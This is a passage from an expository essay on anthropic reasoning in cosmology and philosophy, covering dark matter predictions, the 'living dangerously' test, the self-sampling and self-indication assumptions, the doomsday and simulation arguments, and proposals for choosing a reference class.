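The three ways of reasoning lead to different predictions about a property of dark matter that we have not yet observed. There is about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, and physicists have proposed many candidates for it, including black holes left over from the early universe and hypothetical particles called axions. Suppose several kinds exist and the density of each varies independently from universe to universe.

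Under bottom-up reasoning, we should expect one kind to dominate. If there are five kinds and the density of each could fall anywhere across forty powers of ten, two of them will rarely have similar densities. Aguirre and Tegmark estimate that, on average, 0.1 other kinds will have a density within a factor of ten of the densest one. Azhar (2018), in *Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse*, corrects their formula, which lowers the figure to about 0.06 but doesn't change the conclusion.

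Top-down reasoning takes the observed total as given and asks for the most probable way to divide it. Write η_i for the density of kind i relative to ordinary matter, and η_obs for the observed total of about 5. Aguirre and Tegmark assume that the prior probability of each density, per unit of its logarithm, is proportional to η_i raised to a power β_i. If all the powers are positive and β is their sum, the most probable division is

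η_i = (β_i/β) × η_obs

With two kinds and exponents of 1 and 2, β is 3. If the total density is 5, the first kind gets a third of it, about 1.7, and the second gets two-thirds, about 3.3, so the two densities are similar even though the physics of the two kinds is unrelated. As a check, multiplying the first density by the square of the second gives 18.5, compared with 15.6 for an even split and 10.1 for a split of 0.5 and 4.5.

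The later paper has a similar formula but defines the exponents per unit of density, so a flat prior has exponent 0 there and exponent 1 in the earlier paper. Exponents of 1 and 2 therefore describe steeper priors in the later paper. If we convert the priors in the example, their exponents become 0 and 1, and the later formula gives the first kind no density. The peak of a probability curve can move when we change the variable on the axis. The average doesn't move, and for these priors it is one-third and two-thirds in either version. There is an 80 per cent chance that each kind supplies at least a tenth of the total, so the forecast of similar densities still holds.

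Anthropic reasoning gives the same prediction if observers become rarer as the total density of dark matter rises above the observed value. The kinds of dark matter whose priors favour high densities then share a single limit on their total density. But there can't be very many of these kinds, because together they would raise the total to a level where observers are already rare. If observers instead become more common as dark matter increases, only priors that favour low densities can explain the observed total. One kind with an improbably high density is then more likely than several, so we should expect a single kind to dominate.

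Azhar shows that top-down reasoning can also accommodate a single dominant kind of dark matter if we drop the assumption that we are typical. Finding out what dark matter is made of would therefore not settle which way of reasoning is right.

### Living dangerously

Aguirre doubted that anyone would soon complete a full calculation, so he suggested two signs of anthropic selection that don't require one.

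The first is that we should live near the edge of the habitable range, which physicists call living dangerously. Under a flat prior for Λ, there are ten times as many universes between 1 and 10 as between 0.1 and 1. This pattern continues until Λ is so large that observers start to disappear, so a typical observer should find a Λ close to the upper limit. One exception is a prior that gives every tenfold step within the habitable range the same weight and is large only far outside it. Selection then explains why we don't see the huge values, but we could be anywhere inside the range.

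Whether our Λ fits depends on the proxy. In Garriga and Vilenkin's formula, our universe is close to the edge. The share of matter in large galaxies is already a third of what it would be if Λ were zero, and at ten times our Λ it would be about 3 per cent. In Sorini and colleagues' model, our universe is near the maximum for star formation, and Λ would have to be much larger before stars became scarce. To choose between these proxies, we would need to know whether observers require a large galaxy, which is unknown.

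Aguirre's second sign is further coincidences. Dark energy, dark matter, ordinary matter and neutrinos have densities within a couple of orders of magnitude of one another, for no known reason. If observers need particular combinations of densities, that could explain the coincidence, and we should expect to discover more, such as several kinds of dark matter with similar densities. There are exceptions here too, for instance if the priors favour low densities or are correlated.

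Two results count against simple versions of the idea. First, Aguirre and Tegmark tested it on the masses of the three kinds of neutrino. If these varied independently with flat priors, their total should be about 3 eV (an electron's mass is about 500,000 eV), with differences of about 1 eV between them. By 2004 observations had limited the total to about 0.42 eV, and the measured differences were far smaller than 1 eV. They rejected independent flat priors and concluded that the masses probably share a common origin. Second, the Sun formed at about the time dark energy overtook matter, and Sorini and colleagues find that selection for stars would not generally produce this coincidence. In a universe with 100 times our Λ, half the stars would have formed by about 20 billion years, when dark energy would already outweigh matter by a factor of 10^14.

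The dark matter forecast remains untested. In 2026 *Axiverse Lampposts* still calculated anthropic weights for axion dark matter by assuming that the number of observers per baryon is constant within a certain range of dark matter densities and negligible outside it. Aguirre thinks the anthropic approach would lose almost all its appeal if it turned out that physicists have already found all the basic ingredients of the universe and that its constants lie well inside a large habitable region.

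## The same choices in the doomsday and simulation arguments

The question of which observers to count ourselves among also arises outside cosmology. Philosophers faced it when they asked how long humanity will last and whether we live in a computer simulation. Both answers depend on which observers we might have been, and on whether a theory should be considered more probable because it contains more of them.

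### Two rules for weighing a theory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses two rules in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for theories in which many observers exist. Bostrom defends a version of SSA and rejects SIA.

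Suppose a theory contains n_R observers in our reference class, and n_E of them share our evidence. Each rule multiplies the theory's prior probability by a weight:

SSA weight = n_E / n_R

SIA weight = n_E

We can derive the SIA weight in two steps. A theory with twice as many observers offers twice as many chances for us to exist, so we first multiply its weight by n_R. We then multiply by n_E/n_R, the fraction of those observers who share our evidence. The n_R cancels, so the choice of reference class makes no difference under SIA.

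Aguirre's P_O, the share of all O-objects that lie in universes with given constants, has the form of an SSA weight. O corresponds to the reference class, and the constants correspond to the evidence. Aguirre doesn't make this comparison himself. He cites *Anthropic Bias* only as containing a similar scheme for choosing what to condition on.

His procedure therefore gives no extra weight to theories with more observers. Suppose one theory predicts the small multiverse of type A and type B universes, and a rival predicts a million copies of it. The chance that a random observer is in type A is 0.9 per cent under both theories, so people who find themselves in type A have no reason to prefer either. SIA, by contrast, would favour the rival by a million to one.

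### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. About 10^11 humans have lived so far. Suppose the total will be either 2×10^11 or 2×10^14, and we consider these equally likely before we take into account our birth rank, which is our place in the order of all human births. Exactly one person has our rank under each theory, so n_E is 1 in both. The SSA weights are 1/(2×10^11) and 1/(2×10^14), which favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. The chance of a long future falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, although we have learned nothing about wars, asteroids or diseases.

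Under SIA both weights are 1, so the odds stay even. The larger population makes our existence 1,000 times as likely, but our early birth rank cancels that factor.

The SSA result depends on whether our distant successors belong to the reference class, which SSA by itself doesn't settle. *Homo sapiens* might stop at 2×10^11 under both theories, with the long future belonging to descendants so altered that we would hesitate to call them human. If the class contains only *Homo sapiens*, n_R is then the same under both theories, and SSA gives no reason to favor either. If it also includes the altered descendants, the result is again 1,000 to 1.

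It also matters whether the members of the class are people or whole civilisations. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose citizens don't know which kind they live in. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. If the large civilisations are 1,000 times as populous, an ordinary citizen should be 99.9 per cent sure of living in one. The astronomer should be only 50 per cent sure, because there are as many astronomers in small civilisations as in large ones. Garriga and Vilenkin think both are right, because they have different information about who they are.

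Aguirre discussed this problem in his 2013 lecture, when he considered choosing "observer" as the thing we are a random example of. His slides plot the birthrate over time under two theories, with the number of observers born before us as the observation. This is the doomsday argument, though the slides don't use the word "doomsday", and he presents it as one of the "strange paradoxes" that follow from assuming we are typical observers. He had defended typicality in the 2005 paper, arguing that we need some assumption to connect the calculation with what we see and that it is hard to think of a more reasonable one.

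Bostrom objects to avoiding the paradox by adopting SIA, using the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two equally plausible theories, one predicting a universe with 10^24 observers and the other a universe with 10^36. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Even if the result favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the larger one a million times more likely.

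Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give an astronomical version. Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only her own memories. She doesn't know how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet, or how likely it is to produce conscious observers. For each of these probabilities, she gives every power of ten the same prior weight. If she then weights the possibilities by how many chances they offer for someone with her memories to exist, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, and so almost sure that alien life exists, without any evidence from outside her cell.

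The cosmologist Ken Olum defends SIA despite this objection. Garriga and Vilenkin call his arguments persuasive but add that the rule is still somewhat controversial.

### Doomsday with many civilisations

The classic doomsday argument leaves out other civilisations. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), Joshua Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that inflation gives a reason to include them. Every civilisation has an early stage, whether or not it lasts. If a tenth of civilisations last, then a tenth of the people in an early stage belong to one that will last, and our early birth rank is not evidence about whether ours will.

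However, the argument can be made in another form, known as the universal doomsday argument. If many civilisations lasted, nearly all people would live in the late stages of long-lived civilisations. Finding ourselves in an early stage is therefore evidence that few civilisations last, and that ours probably won't.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, work out how strong it is. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that last, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The probability that a random person lives in an early stage is 1/(1 + f(R − 1)). If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, our chance of a long future is

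1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

With R = 1,000, as in the example above, this gives 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the classic argument. With R = 1,000,000, it gives 7 per cent, compared with one in a million. The classic argument gives much lower figures because it allows only two possibilities, that every civilisation lasts or that none does.

Adding more threats lowers the chance of survival. If civilisations face two independent threats, and every survival rate is equally likely for each, the chance falls to 1 per cent when R is a million. With three threats it is 0.2 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent without the doomsday argument.

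The result is also sensitive to guesses about unlikely cases. Gerig and colleagues suppose that half of civilisations survive each threat but that we don't know how many threats there are. Under both of the priors they try for that number, the chance of survival is about 40 per cent before we consider our birth rank (the paper prints about 80, but its formulas give half that). After we consider it, the chance falls to about 2 per cent under one prior and, with R at a billion, to about 4 in a million under the other. The more pessimistic prior makes large numbers of threats less unlikely, and the doomsday argument then raises the probability of those cases further.

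These calculations assume SSA. SIA again cancels the argument completely, and Gerig and colleagues report that they disagree about whether to accept SIA. The calculations also assume that the universe is finite or that someone has solved the measure problem, because otherwise "the fraction of civilisations that last" has no definite value.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, begins with the idea that advanced civilisations might run detailed simulations of their ancestors. The simulated people would have minds and experiences like ours. Bostrom calculates what fraction of all people with our kind of experiences are simulated:

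f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive long enough to have the technology, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N is the average number each of these runs. The formula assumes that a simulation contains about as many people as the original history. If 1 per cent of civilisations survive long enough, a tenth of those want to run simulations, and these run a million each on average, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every original. The fraction of people who are simulated is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent.

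Bostrom then applies a principle of indifference. If a fraction x of the people with our kind of experiences are simulated, and we have no information about whether we are, our credence that we are simulated should be x. He concludes only that at least one of these is true: almost no civilisations reach the required stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated.

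This works only if simulated people are in our reference class, which requires that a computer can produce conscious experience, as Bostrom assumes. Anyone who disagrees can leave simulated people out of the class, and then the fraction has no bearing on us. In another respect the class is less contentious than the one in the doomsday argument, because it contains only people whose experiences resemble ours, whereas the doomsday argument compares us with people who know that they live much later. Bostrom points out this difference, which lets one consistently accept the simulation argument and reject the doomsday argument.

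SIA avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion, but it also makes it more likely that we are simulated. Suppose two theories are equally plausible beforehand and agree on the number of original people, but one has no simulations and the other has 1,000 for every original history. Under SSA, with everyone who has our kind of experiences as the reference class, the theories keep equal weight, and the chance that we are simulated is just under 50 per cent. Under SIA, the theory with simulations gets 1,001 times the weight because it contains 1,001 times as many people like us, and the chance rises to 99.8 per cent.

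The numbers so far have been finite, but eternal inflation would produce infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many originals, so f_sim would depend on the order of counting, just as the odds of a type A universe do. Under the proper-time cutoff, simulated people would be vanishingly rare because of the youngness paradox, even if their simulation started only a second after the original history. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the ratio would stay close to 1,000 to 1 if civilisations ran their simulations within a million years or so, since space hardly stretches in that time. The proper-time cutoff has already been rejected for other reasons, but without some measure f_sim has no value, so we can't apply indifference to it. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, make the corresponding point about the ratio of ordinary observers to Boltzmann brains.

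SIA doesn't avoid this difficulty. It needs no reference class, but it compares the total number of observers in one theory with the total in another. We would then have to favor any theory with infinitely many people like us over every finite rival with certainty, which is an extreme form of the presumptuous philosopher problem. If both theories are infinite, we would have to compare one infinity with another. With a cutoff, we can calculate what share of one multiverse's observers are simulated, but to compare totals we would also have to decide how large a piece of one multiverse to compare with a given piece of the other.

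### Are we typical of anything?

SSA and the last of Aguirre's seven ingredients both treat us as if we had been drawn at random, although no such draw took place. Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy in *Are We Typical?* (2007) and illustrate it with two theories about Jupiter. In one, intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber those on Earth. In the other, Jupiter is uninhabited. The physicist Sean Carroll retells the case in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), with Jovians making up over 99 per cent of the solar system's observers. If our reference class includes all of these observers, finding that we are human favours the theory without Jovians by more than 100 to 1, and we have nearly ruled them out without looking at Jupiter.

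Hartle and Srednicki add that they are both human. If each were a separate random draw, the factor would be squared, to 10,000 to 1, which is plainly wrong. They propose judging a theory only by the probability it gives that our data exist at least once, which makes the number of Jovians irrelevant.

Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replies that this rule would make much of cosmology untestable. In his example, a theory predicts one region where observers see result 1 and 999 regions where they see result 2. Both results are certain to exist somewhere, so under Hartle and Srednicki's rule each has a probability of 1, and the probabilities add up to 2. Page argues that the probabilities of everything we might observe must add up to 1, which gives 0.001 for result 1 and 0.999 for result 2. If a rival theory reverses the numbers and we see result 1, the observation favours the rival by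 999 to 1 under Page's rule, but supports both theories equally under Hartle and Srednicki's. In a large enough universe practically every possible result occurs somewhere, so practically every theory would pass their test. Page considers this a cheat, "like putting the theory on steroids". He agrees that no physical process selected us, but thinks we should calculate as if one had.

Garriga and Vilenkin defend typicality with a betting argument. If everyone in Page's first theory bets on result 2, 999 regions win and one loses. They also deny that typicality rules out the Jovians. Someone who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system should, under SIA, favour the populous theory by 100 to 1. When he looks out of the window and sees Earth, that factor cancels. This works, but it relies on SIA, the rule that led to the presumptuous philosopher. Carroll gets the same result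 more simply by restricting the class to observers who share our data, since we already know that we aren't Jovians.

Page's objection seems decisive against the original proposal, and in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) no longer rely on that proposal for very large universes. They test a physical theory together with an assumption about which observers we might be, and call the pair a framework. Suppose a universe goes through 100 cycles and we see that ours is red. One theory says all the cycles are red, and the other says only ten are. Seeing red favours the first theory by 10 to 1 if we assume we are typical of all observers, but it favours neither theory if we assume we are typical only of observers who see red.

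Srednicki and Hartle also compare the two assumptions while keeping the second theory fixed. The assumption that we are typical of those who see red is then favoured by 10 to 1, because it makes red certain. They admit that this result is trivial. Any assumption that places us among people who see what we see will be favoured in the same way, so existing data can't fairly test typicality unless we penalise such assumptions in advance. Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, studies more general versions of this model. He finds that assuming we are typical makes our data more likely when the theory is fixed, but not always when the theory can vary too. He concludes that we should look for the best framework and infer from it how typical we are.

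New observations provide a better test. If a theory says that most observers with our memories are Boltzmann brains, and we assume that we are equally likely to be any of these observers, the continuing order of the world rules out the theory and the assumption together. Page and other defenders of typicality would give up the theory. Srednicki and Hartle would also consider keeping it and assuming instead that we are ordinary observers, because a Boltzmann brain couldn't trust the evidence that led it to believe in Boltzmann brains. This argument is less convincing for ancestor simulations, because a faithful simulation would give its inhabitants a fairly accurate picture of history and physics.

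### Two proposals for fixing the class

In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, the physicist Lee Smolin objects that a reasonable change of ensemble can easily turn a typicality argument with a true conclusion into one with a false conclusion. A rule for choosing the reference class would answer this objection.

Garriga and Vilenkin argue that the ideal reference class contains all the observers in the multiverse whose information is identical to ours, including irrelevant details like the name of one's dog. When these observers make a measurement, they split into groups with different results, and the probability of each result is the share of the class that gets it. The class includes any simulated people who have exactly our memories. It leaves out everyone with a later birth rank, so the classic doomsday argument cannot be made with this class.

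This is a sensible way to forecast the next measurement, but we can't use it to judge a theory by data we already have. With this class n_E equals n_R, so every theory that contains at least one observer like us gets an SSA weight of 1. To explain a known constant, Garriga and Vilenkin have to widen the class again and choose what to ignore, which brings back the original problem. In *Universal Doomsday*, Vilenkin uses a much wider class, everyone who ever lives. Garriga and Vilenkin also set aside the measure problem, though they acknowledge that their class has infinitely many members.

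Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class hardly matters as long as the class is large enough for the question. They multiply the probability that Alice exists by the probability of picking her from the class. If she is Welsh and the class is everyone in Wales and the United States, the product is proportional to the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population. If Alice knows nothing else about the two countries and considers every share equally likely, being Welsh raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from a half to three-quarters. Widening the class to Britain and North America changes the denominator, but the Welsh share of the wider class is the Welsh share of Britain times the British share of the class, so Alice's evidence still favours a higher value of each.

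Their method avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, because Alice's existence now rules out only theories in which there would probably be no observers at all. But the doomsday argument still applies. If N people will ever live, the chance of picking Alice is 1/N, so in our example the smaller total is again favored by 1,000 to 1. Brewer and colleagues accept the consequences, including the odd one that the last human alive could apply the argument backwards and infer that few people had lived before her. They reply that she would have much better evidence about the past than we have about the future.

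Brewer and colleagues are right that a reference class can be too small. We can't use a class that excludes altered descendants to work out whether they will follow us. But their claim about larger classes is weaker than it looks. Suppose that 2×10^17 other mammals live whatever happens to us, and that we widen the class to all mammals. The chance of picking Alice is then almost the same under both theories, and the odds fall from 1,000:1 to about 1.001:1. To restore the old odds, we would have to assume that the number of other mammals rises in proportion to the number of people.
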